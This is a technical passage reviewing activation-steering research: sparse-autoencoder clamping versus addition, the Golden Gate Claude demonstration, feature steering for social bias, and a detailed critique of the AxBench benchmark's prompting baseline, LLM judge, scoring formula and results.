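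A feature is inactive on most text, so clamping and plain addition do the same thing at most tokens when the model is writing about something else. They differ once the concept appears. If steering toward baseball succeeds, the answer fills up with words about baseball and the feature starts to activate on them. Plain addition then adds to that activation, while clamping adds less.

Templeton and colleagues measure the target in multiples of the highest value that the feature reached on the SAE's training data. At a target of 10 times that maximum, $z_f$ can't normally exceed a tenth of $t$, so clamping moves every token by between 90 and 100 percent of $t$, which is almost the same as adding a constant. The difference becomes important when the target is close to the feature's natural range. Wu and colleagues later compared the two methods in AxBench.

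Steering with an SAE therefore differs from steering with DiffMean only in the direction and the rule that sets how much of it to add. The SAE's direction comes from a dictionary learned without labels, while DiffMean's comes from labeled examples. Either rule can be used with either direction. An operator can add an SAE decoder direction at constant strength, or measure how far an activation already lies along a DiffMean vector and add enough to reach a fixed level.

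Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, so an experimenter who changes only one has to push it harder. They mostly tried targets between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum observed activation. A negative target subtracts the feature's decoder direction, although the encoder itself never outputs a negative value. At around ±100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

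### Golden Gate Claude

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have.

Other features changed what the model did with a task rather than the topic it talked about. One responded to mistakes in computer code. Clamping it to 3 times its maximum made Claude invent an error message for correct code. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum made Claude overlook a misspelled variable name and give the result that the code would have produced without the mistake. Another feature responded to functions that add numbers. When it was clamped to 5 times its maximum while Claude read a function that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function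 returned a sum. These outputs are fluent and self-consistent, which is hard to explain if clamping just damages the model until it produces words related to the feature.

On May 23, 2024, two days after the paper appeared, Anthropic made a version of the model available on its public website for 24 hours with the bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes some typical answers. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The model mentioned the bridge in its replies to most queries, relevant or not.

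Anthropic distinguished the demonstration from prompting and finetuning, since no one had told the model to play a bridge and no extra training had altered its weights. The company called the change "precise, surgical". The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (2024), described it as adding a bridge vector to the model's internal representation of every word. That description is nearly exact at 10 times the feature's maximum activation, the strength in the paper's example.

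The demonstration showed that one feature in a commercial model could dominate its answers while leaving them readable, but it is limited as evidence about steering. Anthropic picked the feature out of millions and didn't report how often the bridge appeared, how much worse the answers became, or how the same model would have responded to a system prompt telling it to mention the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues made one small comparison with difference-in-means vectors. They took seven cases where clamping had already worked and where one or two example texts had been enough to find the feature. For each case, they computed a vector from the same examples, using the activation at the last token, and adjusted its strength by hand. The vector steered about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors,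 only the feature gave useful results.

The test conditions favored the features. The comparison used only cases where clamping had already succeeded, and each mean difference came from only one or two examples, which leaves much irrelevant content in the vector. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that with more examples, vectors might work as well as features or better. They expected SAEs to be valuable mainly for finding concepts that no one would have thought to look for.

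### Twenty-nine features and social bias

Five months later, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic measured how steering with features affects test scores. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used 29 features related to social bias and politics from Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE with 34 million features. The researchers steered with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They describe the method as adding a constant in the feature's direction, but for details they refer to the May paper, which used clamping. To see how much general ability the model kept, they measured its accuracy on two knowledge tests, MMLU and PubMedQA. They used BBQ to measure its reliance on stereotypes across nine kinds of bias, and further multiple-choice questions to ask for its views on abortion and immigration.

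Accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed close to normal at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that roughly the same range held for all 29 features. If the strengths are multiples of each feature's maximum, as in the May paper, the Golden Gate setting of 10 was twice the upper limit of this range, and the model would probably do worse on knowledge tests at that setting.

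Steering too hard also spoiled written answers. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) shows how the model completed a sentence about asking a nurse a question at different steering strengths for a feature labeled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "she" and one with "he". At a strength of 5, it wrote "she" and noted that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. At 12, it strayed from the nurse and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

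Within the safe range, some features had the effects expected from their labels. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives and balance from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3 percent, the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent, while accuracy on BBQ stayed steady. A feature for neutrality also reduced bias across all nine categories but slightly lowered accuracy.

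Other features had effects that their labels wouldn't predict. Raising the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have dwelt on gender so much that the test counted its answers as biased. They add that a label describes the topic of the text that activates a feature, not whether turning the feature up will make the model more or less biased. The same feature also raised the age bias score by 13 percent, although it doesn't necessarily respond to text about age.

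The political questions allow a rough comparison with prompting. Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and measured the effect of each set on both topics. The table compares the effect of moving two features from −5 to 5 with the effect of changing from a generally favorable prompt to a moderately opposed one. The figures for features appear to be percentage points, since the researchers describe a fall from 25 percent to near zero as a decrease of 25 percent.

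| What changed | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for anti-abortion views | +50 points | +21.6 points |
| Prompt about abortion | 12.8% to 83.0% (+70.2) | 16.3% to 51.5% (+35.2) |
| Feature for immigrants taking jobs | not reported | +3.9 points |
| Prompt about immigration | 29.6% to 51.9% (+22.3) | 4.3% to 51.9% (+47.6) |

The prompts changed answers on their own topics more than the features did, but they were no more selective. The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration 43 percent as much as answers about abortion, compared with 50 percent for the abortion prompts. Some of this spillover may reflect correlations between political opinions in the model's training text, in which case no steering method would easily avoid it. The immigration feature is a worse failure because it hardly changed answers about immigration, while the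 anti-abortion feature changed them more than five times as much.

Prompting also had unexpected effects. Telling the model that it was strongly against abortion in all circumstances produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68 percent) than telling it that it was generally opposed (83 percent). Durmus and colleagues concluded that neither method was clearly better and that the better choice probably depends on the use.

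The experiment covered 29 features out of millions and relied on multiple-choice questions, with ten sampled answers to each, so small differences may be noise. Steering applied to the user's question as well as the model's answer, and may have changed how the model understood the question. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of clamping a refusal feature, cites these results as similar to its own practical findings.

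### Autoencoders against vectors and prompts

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs with well-made steering vectors on written text, which neither Anthropic experiment did. It used four openly available models, GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Bhalla and colleagues chose ten simple concepts inspired by Golden Gate Claude, including chess, coffee, snow, yoga and San Francisco, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" The model continued each prompt for 30 tokens, and steering counted as successful if the continuation contained the concept's word or phrase. A Llama model graded coherence, including relevance to the prompt. Its grades correlated with those of human readers at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

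Bhalla and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to make steering vectors from 200 pairs of sentences, averaging over all tokens because this worked much better than using only the last one. For the SAEs, they searched Neuronpedia's labels for a feature that matched each concept. They also tested linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which converts an activation into a score for every possible next token. They ran this conversion backwards to turn a higher score for "yoga" into a change to the activation. The tuned lens works the same way but adds a learned correction.

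Prompting beat every internal method on the trade-off between success and coherence, though Bhalla and colleagues couldn't include it for GPT-2, which had no instruction tuning. The lenses came next, inserting the concept in about 50 to 60 percent of outputs while keeping coherence within one point of the unsteered model's average. SAEs, probes and steering vectors did worse, and needed much larger changes to the activations to reach a reasonable success rate. In a later revision, they added ReFT-r1, a direction trained for steering that came from AxBench. On Gemma, it was the only other internal method that could match the lenses' success rate.

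The outputs illustrate the coherence scores. With the yoga feature at its best strength, Gemma wrote that the coolest wildlife it had spotted was a yoga class in a tree, then began to repeat itself. At the highest strength, it wrote about a favorite museum that was "a sequence that is a sequence". The steering vector did no better, producing a few repetitive sentences about practicing yoga at its best strength and repeating the word "initially" at its highest.

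Bhalla and colleagues attribute the SAEs' results mostly to bad labels. A feature labeled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans, including coffee beans, and only sometimes made the model mention coffee. The researchers suspect that the vectors and probes picked up accidental patterns in the training sentences. The probes classified every test sentence correctly but steered poorly, as one would expect from Marks and Tegmark's argument about separating directions.

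Their version of SAE steering may also have contributed. They set the chosen feature to a multiple of whichever feature was strongest at that token, so the target changed from token to token. They also passed on the edited reconstruction without adding the error back, so the SAEs altered every activation even before any steering. Templeton and colleagues' procedure avoids that damage. The test also suited the lenses particularly well, because it required the model to produce a specific word, and a lens works by raising a specific word's score.

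The lenses had less of an advantage on the broader concepts of religious speech, gendered language and answering in French. Prompting was again generally the best method, especially for French, which the logit lens couldn't attempt. No internal method worked consistently across models and concepts, and one failed output for religion included the claim that the piano is "actually a Christian Muslim".

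Bhalla and colleagues also compared the directions in which each method moved the activations. The SAE edits were somewhat similar in direction to the steering vectors and probes but nearly perpendicular to the lens edits, even for concepts on which all the methods succeeded. They tentatively suggest that SAE features, vectors and probes tend to represent the text the model has just processed, while the lenses represent the text it is about to generate.

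## How AxBench measures steering, January 2025

By late 2024, researchers had judged steering by answer letters, word counts and hand-picked outputs, which made their results hard to compare. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that an evaluation should test open-ended writing, consider the model's probabilities as well as the text it produces, allow comparison between behaviors, and include an informative baseline.

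Tests of contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 illustrate the first two points. Asked in a multiple-choice question to authorize a more formal way of speaking, a model steered toward corrigibility chose yes. Without the listed choices, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization. In another test, a model steered toward immediate rewards gave the words "latter" (waiting) and "immediate" the same probability, 0.39. It wrote that it would rather wait a year for a better car, which looks like a failure, but a second sample could easily have favored the immediate reward.

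Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that July. It compares internal steering methods with prompting and finetuning, using open-ended requests and grading every concept on the same scale. It doesn't subtract the unsteered model's score, and it grades only the generated text, not the model's probabilities.

### Concepts, models and procedure

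AxBench has four steering tasks, which use the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B, at layers 20 and 31. For each task, Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts from the automatic labels that Neuronpedia attaches to Gemma Scope features. They call this collection Concept500. Each concept is therefore a short English description with a corresponding SAE feature.

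Methods that learn from examples get 144 examples for each concept, half of which contain the concept. Wu and colleagues published the data and code, so others can reuse the data or generate more for different concepts.

1. Train each method on the examples for the chosen model and layer.
2. Run AxBench's separate test of concept detection, which also records the largest value that each concept reaches along its vector.
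3. Take ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of requests for testing assistants.
4. Let the steered model answer each instruction at 14 steering factors, from 0.2 to 5 times that largest value, and stop each answer at 128 tokens.
5. Grade the answers, use five of the instructions to choose the best factor for the concept, and report the grades at that factor on the other five.

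The instructions usually have nothing to do with the concept. For example, Jørgensen and Hansen drew instructions from the same set that ask for the history of Walt Disney and how to say "good evening" in French. The model has to answer the instruction while also including a concept that wouldn't normally appear in the answer.

For one method on one task, this produces 70,000 answers, of which 2,500 count toward the reported score. Keeping the two sets of instructions separate prevents a method from benefiting from a factor that only happened to suit the test questions. But five answers per factor are little evidence for choosing among 14 factors. If a weak method succeeds on 11 percent of answers at its best factor, and successes are independent, all five answers at that factor will fail 56 percent of the time. The selection could then easily miss the best factor. Prompting has no factor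 to choose, so it can't lose points this way.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues choose a separate factor for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen wrongly describe it as using one factor for all features. In their own experiments, they reduced the noise by generating 20 answers at each strength and repeatedly dividing them between selection and testing.

The limit of 128 tokens, roughly 100 English words, keeps the test affordable. It also cuts many answers off mid-sentence, and AxBench can't detect when a steered model starts well but would become incoherent later in a longer answer.

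### The prompting baseline

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, writes a steering prompt from the description of the concept. Its instructions are to write a prompt that directs a language model to include content related to the concept, and to add examples of the desired behavior if they would help. The steering prompt goes before the Alpaca-Eval instruction, and Gemma runs with its activations unchanged.

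Jørgensen and Hansen follow the same procedure. In their sample prompt, they first tell the model it "must always incorporate the concept of baseball into your responses" and then give the instruction, a request for a poem.

This baseline takes very little effort because nobody has to write or tune the prompts by hand. AxBench doesn't show how much GPT-4o-mini's writing contributes, and a fixed sentence with the concept inserted might work as well. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the two kinds of prompt separately in an evaluation suite modeled partly on AxBench.

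### Three grades and a harmonic mean

GPT-4o-mini also grades each answer, giving separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is.

| Grade | Concept | Instruct | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | Unrelated to the instruction | Not fluent |
| 1 | Present, but only slightly or awkwardly | Slightly or indirectly related | Somewhat fluent, with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing |
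| 2 | Clearly and naturally included | Clearly and directly related | Fluent, with minor problems at most |

The instruct score measures relevance, so a factually wrong answer can still earn a 2. The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of its concept score $C$, instruct score $I$ and fluency score $F$,

$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{I} + \dfrac{1}{F}},$$

with $S = 0$ if any of the three is 0. Only five results are possible, and it doesn't matter which score is the low one.

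| The three scores | Calculation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) | 2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) | 1.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 / (1 + 1 + 1) | 1 |
| Any 0 | Set to zero | 0 |

Jørgensen and Hansen print steered answers that show how the formula scores different failures. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. A concert review that kept mentioning posters got 1 on all three, and so 1 overall. The guide to Beijing, written for someone who had asked about Montgomery, got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. An ordinary average would have given both the guide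 and the concert review a 1.

An unsteered answer usually gets 0 overall too, because it doesn't mention the concept. A method can therefore score close to zero either because it barely affects the model or because it wrecks the text. Telling these apart requires looking at the three scores separately.

AxBench calculates the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers. Reversing the order would give different results. Suppose one answer scores 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, another scores 0 and 2, and both score 2 for fluency. The average scores are 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. AxBench gives 0, because neither answer both expressed the concept and followed the instruction.

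Plain SAEs average 0.165 over the four tasks. Each answer scores either 0 or between 1 and 2, so this average means that between 8.25 and 16.5 percent of answers scored above 0, not that every answer contains a faint trace of the concept. For example, the average would be 0.165 if 11 percent of answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. An average score on AxBench therefore mostly measures how often a method meets all three requirements at once.

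### Choices that could tilt the comparison

Taking the concepts from SAE labels helps SAEs because every concept in the test has a feature assigned to it. An operator who starts with their own concept may find no suitable feature in the dictionary. But it also makes SAE scores depend on the accuracy of the labels. If increasing a feature brings up something other than what its label describes, the judge marks the concept as absent. DiffMean and prompting don't have this problem, because they start from the label's wording and never use the feature. A low SAE score could therefore reflect a bad direction or a good direction with the wrong label.

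Many of the labels also concern a single token, such as a word or symbol, instead of a subject, which makes them odd targets for steering. If a label were "the word 'from'", for example, an unsteered model could earn a good concept score because nearly any fluent answer contains the word, and steering harder could only damage the text. For a rarer token, increasing the feature might make the model repeat it, while a prompt can ask the model to use it in a sentence. Jørgensen and Hansen found that prompting also scored better when they used simpler labels, which suggests that AxBench's labels made the task harder for more than one method.

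AxBench steers the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B model, but the SAEs for its two Gemma-2-2B tasks were trained on the base model. Gemma Scope included SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model at the layers AxBench tests. The mismatch probably explains little of the result, since plain SAEs averaged about 0.16 to 0.17 with both models, although this isn't a controlled comparison because the models also differ in size.

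Supervision is a larger difference. DiffMean learns from 144 examples of the concept, written as answers to requests, which is also the form of the test. A plain SAE gets no examples of the concept. An operator who can buy the examples for less than a cent has no reason to object to the benchmark over this difference. It matters more when judging whether SAEs have found useful directions, because only DiffMean benefits from the examples.

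AxBench partly addresses this with a variant called SAE-A, which uses the labeled examples to choose a feature. It picks the feature with the highest AUROC, the probability that the feature has a higher value on a random text with the concept than on one without it. SAE-A averaged 0.157, slightly below the plain SAEs. Choosing a feature that detects the concept well didn't make SAEs competitive, but AxBench didn't test choosing features by what they make the model write.

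The examples also put DiffMean at a disadvantage, because different models wrote the two sets and the vector picks up the difference in style. Yang and colleagues removed this difference in their own data by having one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both answers to each instruction, one with the concept and one without.

Prompting has an advantage in AxBench because GPT-4o-mini both writes the prompt and grades the answer, using the same description of the concept. If it interprets a vague description in an unusual way, it will tend to do so both times. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the positive training examples, so the methods that learn from them may share some of this advantage, but a plain SAE does not. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that a single model often both generates and evaluates the outputs, citing AxBench among several steering studies.

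AxBench also has no tests for damage outside the answers it grades. Yang and colleagues point out that it measures side effects only on fluency and instruction following, so it could miss a vector that leaves both intact but makes the model worse at mathematics or easier to talk into harmful answers. Their suite adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to attempts to elicit harmful answers.

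### How far the judge agrees with people

AxBench's results depend on whether GPT-4o-mini grades answers roughly as people would. Human grading would be impractical with 70,000 answers for each method and task, and counting words won't work for most of the concepts. A list of wedding words can show whether a model is writing about weddings, but Pres and colleagues note that abstract behaviors have no such vocabulary.

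*MetaSteer* compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with one postgraduate student's on 50 outputs, 25 of them from AxBench. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently two raters score the same items, was about 0.70. The version used ignores any constant gap between the raters, so it wouldn't reveal a judge that was uniformly too strict.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports a larger check of a judge that used the same three criteria and 0-to-2 scale. The researchers themselves graded 1,200 outputs without knowing which model or method had produced them. They found sufficient agreement with the judge on the concept and fluency, but less on the instruction. In 176 cases, the person gave an instruct score of 1, meaning the output was weakly related to the request, and the judge gave a 2. Apart from these cases, agreement on the instruction was close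 to agreement on the other two criteria.

Such lenient scoring would favor methods that pull answers off topic. One output in Jørgensen and Hansen looks like an example. The instruction was to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. With a "dinosaur" feature turned up, Gemma produced names for a dinosaur channel, including "Fossil Hunters", and the judge gave the answer 2 for following the instruction. The answer scored 1.5 overall, but would have scored 1.2 with a 1 for the instruction.

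Random errors in the judge's scores mostly cancel in an average over 2,500 answers, but a larger sample won't correct a consistent error in scoring the kind of text that one method produces. A correlation calculated over a mixture of outputs can't distinguish the two kinds of error, so a proper check would compare the judge's errors for each method separately.

Jørgensen and Hansen looked for such a bias in a small trial with Danish bachelor students. The students tended to be more generous than GPT-4o-mini on some of the scores. They found no clear evidence that the judge favored particular steering methods, but with so few participants they could have missed a moderate bias.

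They also collected answers where they thought the judge had missed the concept, and printed four of them. The judge had given all four a 0 for the concept.

- A "training" feature produced the drawing of a house made from the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth.
- A request to work out a tip led to a calculation full of gold, silver and bronze medals.
- A "cavalry" feature made the model write about a horse when the instruction mentioned only a chicken.
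- A "spain" feature produced a code block with a comment in Spanish.

Correcting these concept scores alone would change only the horse answer's overall score. That answer got 1 for fluency and 1 for the instruction, so raising its concept score to 1 would raise its overall score from 0 to 1. The house and tip calculation answers would stay at 0 because they also got 0 for fluency. The Spanish code would stay at 0 because it got 0 for the instruction, although that grade is also doubtful, since the instruction had asked for a code block.

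Another answer, which AxBench prints as a random sample and not as a failure, raises the same doubt. With an ornithology feature turned up, Gemma wrote that Walt Disney started life as a mousy-looking bird and grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave the concept a 0. If the judge had given it a 2, the answer would have scored 1.2 overall.

An SAE feature is more likely than a prompt to produce such near misses, because it may bring up something adjacent to the concept, which a prompt names outright. This strictness could lower the SAE scores, though nobody has measured by how much. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest giving the judge graded examples, since AxBench gives it only a written description of the scale. *MAxBench* (2026) keeps the three scores but uses the open model Qwen-3.6-27B as its judge instead, so its scores are not directly comparable with AxBench's.

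## What AxBench found

Prompting had the highest average steering score, 0.894 out of 2. DiffMean scored 0.239 and plain SAEs scored 0.165. Finetuning came closer to prompting than either did. LoRA, which finetunes a model by training small added weight matrices, averaged 0.615.

The table gives the scores by model and layer for prompting and for the methods that steer with a single direction.

| Method | Average | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
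|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

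ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. SAE-A is the sparse-autoencoder variant that uses labeled examples to choose a feature. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the axis along which a set of activations varies most. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) uses the axis along which the differences between pairs of activations vary most.

### How far prompting was ahead

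Prompting has two scores for each model, even though a prompt doesn't act at a particular layer, because Wu and colleagues drew a separate set of 500 concepts for each layer. On the 2B model, prompting scored 0.698 on one set and 0.731 on the other, so a gap of about 0.03 between two columns may come from the concepts rather than the layer.

Prompting averaged 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, a rise of about half. DiffMean averaged 0.24 on both, SAEs stayed at about 0.165, and ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The larger model is probably better at following an odd instruction, such as one to work baseball into an answer about Walt Disney. That helps prompting but not a vector whose direction and strength are fixed in advance. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but internal steering showed no sign of catching up with prompting on the larger one.

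DiffMean beat SAEs by 0.074 on average and trailed prompting by 0.655, nearly nine times as much. Most of its lead over SAEs came from the earlier layer of each model, where it was ahead by 0.120 and 0.131, compared with 0.027 and 0.018 at the later layers. Chance could account for the smallest of these gaps. If about 11 percent of answers score 1.5 and the rest score 0, which gives the SAE average, random variation would typically move the difference between two methods by about 0.013 on 2,500 answers. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this estimate treats every answer as independent, while answers about the same concept probably succeed or fail together to some extent.

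The AxBench paper's title says that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Prompting and DiffMean both did, though by very different amounts, but three other simple methods, LAT, PCA and the linear probe, scored below SAEs.

The averages also put bounds on how often each method succeeded. Given AxBench's scoring rules, prompting must have met all three requirements on at least 45 percent of answers, and DiffMean can have met them on at most 24 percent. The possible ranges for DiffMean (12 to 24 percent) and SAEs (8 to 17 percent) overlap, so DiffMean might have succeeded about as often as SAEs and averaged higher because its successful answers were better.

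Wu and colleagues also calculated each method's win rate against plain SAEs on the same concepts, where 50 percent means parity. Prompting's win rate was 94.5 percent and DiffMean's was 58.7 percent, according to the paper's table; its running text gives different figures. Weak methods often score zero on all five test answers for a concept, so many comparisons between DiffMean and SAEs probably ended in a tie at zero. If a tie counts as half a win, these ties pull DiffMean's rate toward 50 percent, so it understates the difference on concepts where at least one method worked. Ties have little effect on prompting's rate because prompting seldom scored zero on all five answers.

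### What happens as the steering factor grows

Wu and colleagues averaged the concept scores and the instruct scores at each steering factor and plotted one average against the other, because a single score at the best factor doesn't show how a method fails at other factors. Each method's curve starts at a low factor, where the model answers the instruction and mostly ignores the concept.

Increasing the steering factor lowered the instruct score for every method. At the later layers, the concept score rose more or less steadily with the factor. At the earlier layers, it rose to a peak and then fell, so the strongest steering produced worse answers and less of the concept than moderate steering did.

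A likely reason is the number of layers that remain after the altered one. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so about 16 of them process an activation altered at layer 10, and if the change is too large, they can produce text unrelated to the concept. Only about six layers follow layer 20, so a change there affects the choice of the next word more directly, and the model may keep repeating words related to the concept long after it has stopped addressing the question. Wu and colleagues measured the curves but didn't test this explanation.

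In an invented example at a late layer, the model's answer changes as the factor increases. At first the model ignores baseball and answers the question well, scoring 0 for the concept and 0 overall. At a higher factor it mentions baseball awkwardly, scoring 1 for the concept, 2 for each of the others and 1.5 overall. At a still higher factor the answer is clearly about baseball but only loosely related to the question, and the phrasing is clumsy. It scores 2 for the concept, 1 for each of the others and 1.2 overall. At the highest factor the model just repeats "baseball", so the concept score may stay at 2 while the overall score returns to 0. An operator who looked only at the concept score could therefore choose the worst of the steered answers. At an early layer, the operator would see the concept score fall when the factor was too high.

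On these curves, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score of the methods plotted at any given instruct score, so its advantage over DiffMean and SAEs doesn't come from steering harder and making answers less relevant. The curves can't show whether the same answers scored well on both measures.

### Good detectors that steered badly

AxBench also tests whether a method can recognize a concept in text. Each method gives every token a value, and the highest value in a passage is the passage's score. AUROC measures how well these scores rank passages with the concept above passages without it, where random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

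| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (overall score) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |

DiffMean ranked about 94 of every 100 pairs correctly, and plain SAEs about 70. SAE-A, which uses labeled examples to choose the feature, raised the AUROC to 0.917 without changing the SAE. The dictionaries therefore contained good detectors for most of the concepts, but the automatic labels often pointed to other features.

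This finding weakens the case against SAEs as detectors, but it also removes one of their attractions, because choosing the right feature requires labeled examples. The same examples are enough to compute a DiffMean vector, which detects slightly better and requires no SAE.

The better detectors were no better at steering. SAE-A scored 0.157 on steering and plain SAEs scored 0.165, a difference that could be due to chance. SAE-A scored lower on three of the four tasks and 0.003 higher on the fourth. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as DiffMean, but its steering score of 0.098 was the lowest in the table.

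The probe's failure fits Marks and Tegmark's argument that the direction that best separates examples with and without a concept may differ from the direction that represents the concept. SAE-A has a different weakness because it picks the feature with the best AUROC, which measures how well the encoder direction detects the concept but not how the decoder direction affects the model's output.

The examples may also have biased the feature selection, because different models wrote the two sets. A feature that responds to GPT-4o-mini's prose would separate the sets fairly well for any concept, and turning it up would change the output's style instead of its topic. Wu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Having one model write both sets would help settle the question.

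High AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detector either, since any given concept is absent from most text. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of passages with the concept and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If the two kinds are equally common, 90 percent of its flags are right. If 100 passages lack the concept for each one that has it, only about 8 percent are right, though the AUROC is the same. Wu and colleagues also released code for a detection test with this 100-to-1 ratio.

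### Clamping against addition

The SAE score of 0.165 comes from adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction at every token. Anthropic's researchers had clamped their features instead, so AxBench might have tested a weaker form of SAE steering than the one behind Golden Gate Claude. Wu and colleagues checked this by clamping the features too, and the average score fell to 0.088, lower than that of any method in the steering table. Oddly, small clamp values had much the same effect as large ones.

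Both results are unexpected given the algebra of clamping. Clamping and addition are identical where the feature is inactive, and nearly identical when the target is far above the feature's usual values, so they should produce similar text at high factors. At low factors, clamping should have a mild effect.

The formula for clamping printed in the AxBench paper may explain the discrepancy. It leaves out two parts of the encoder, the bias and the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope SAEs with both. With $w_f$ for the feature's encoder direction, $b_f$ for its bias and $\theta_f$ for its threshold, the two calculations of the current value are

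$$z_f = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta_f}\left(w_f^\top h + b_f\right) \quad \text{(full encoder)}, \qquad \tilde z_f = w_f^\top h \quad \text{(as printed)}.$$

The full encoder gives exactly 0 whenever the feature is inactive. The shorter version almost never gives 0, because the dot product of an activation with an arbitrary direction is rarely 0, and its output can be large and negative.

Suppose the dot product at some token is −400 and the bias is −20. The sum is −420, far below any positive threshold, so the feature is inactive in the full encoder.

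| Target value | Shift with the full encoder | Shift with the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +20 | +420 |
| 200 | +200 | +600 |

With the full encoder, raising the target tenfold makes the shift ten times as large. With the printed formula, the shift is already large at the lowest target and grows by less than half as the target rises. Small clamp values would then act like large ones, as Wu and colleagues observed. If the dot product were large and positive, the formula would instead subtract the feature's direction at low targets and push the model away from the concept.

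This explanation is inferred from the printed formula, and the code behind the ablation may have used the full encoder. *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope* (Wu, 2024), a tutorial that AxBench's first author wrote four months before the benchmark appeared, includes both the bias and the threshold in its encoder, so the paper may have omitted them only to simplify the formula. A different mistake could also produce the same pattern: if the code passed on the SAE's reconstruction without adding the error back, as Bhalla and colleagues did, it would damage the text at every clamp value, however small.

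In the tutorial, Wu steers with only the SAE's decoder. Wu adds 100 times the decoder direction of a time-travel feature to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and asks it whether people find a poodle or a "doodle" cuter. The model describes poodles normally, then lists the origin of doodles as "Space-travel, time-travel or a blend". This is one chosen output, but it shows that a feature from an SAE trained on the base model can steer the instruction-tuned version and leave most of an answer readable.

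This uncertainty does not affect the score of 0.165, because addition uses only the decoder direction. But it makes AxBench's ablation poor evidence that clamping is worse than addition. A fair test would confirm that inactive features have a value of exactly 0 and that clamping a feature to its existing value leaves the model's output unchanged.

### Later entries on the same tasks

Wu and colleagues keep a public leaderboard of steering results that is open to other researchers' methods. All four of its tasks still use Gemma 2, the 2024 model family from the original tests, so the leaderboard can't show whether prompting's lead has grown or shrunk on newer models. This matters because prompting gained so much between the 2B and 9B models.

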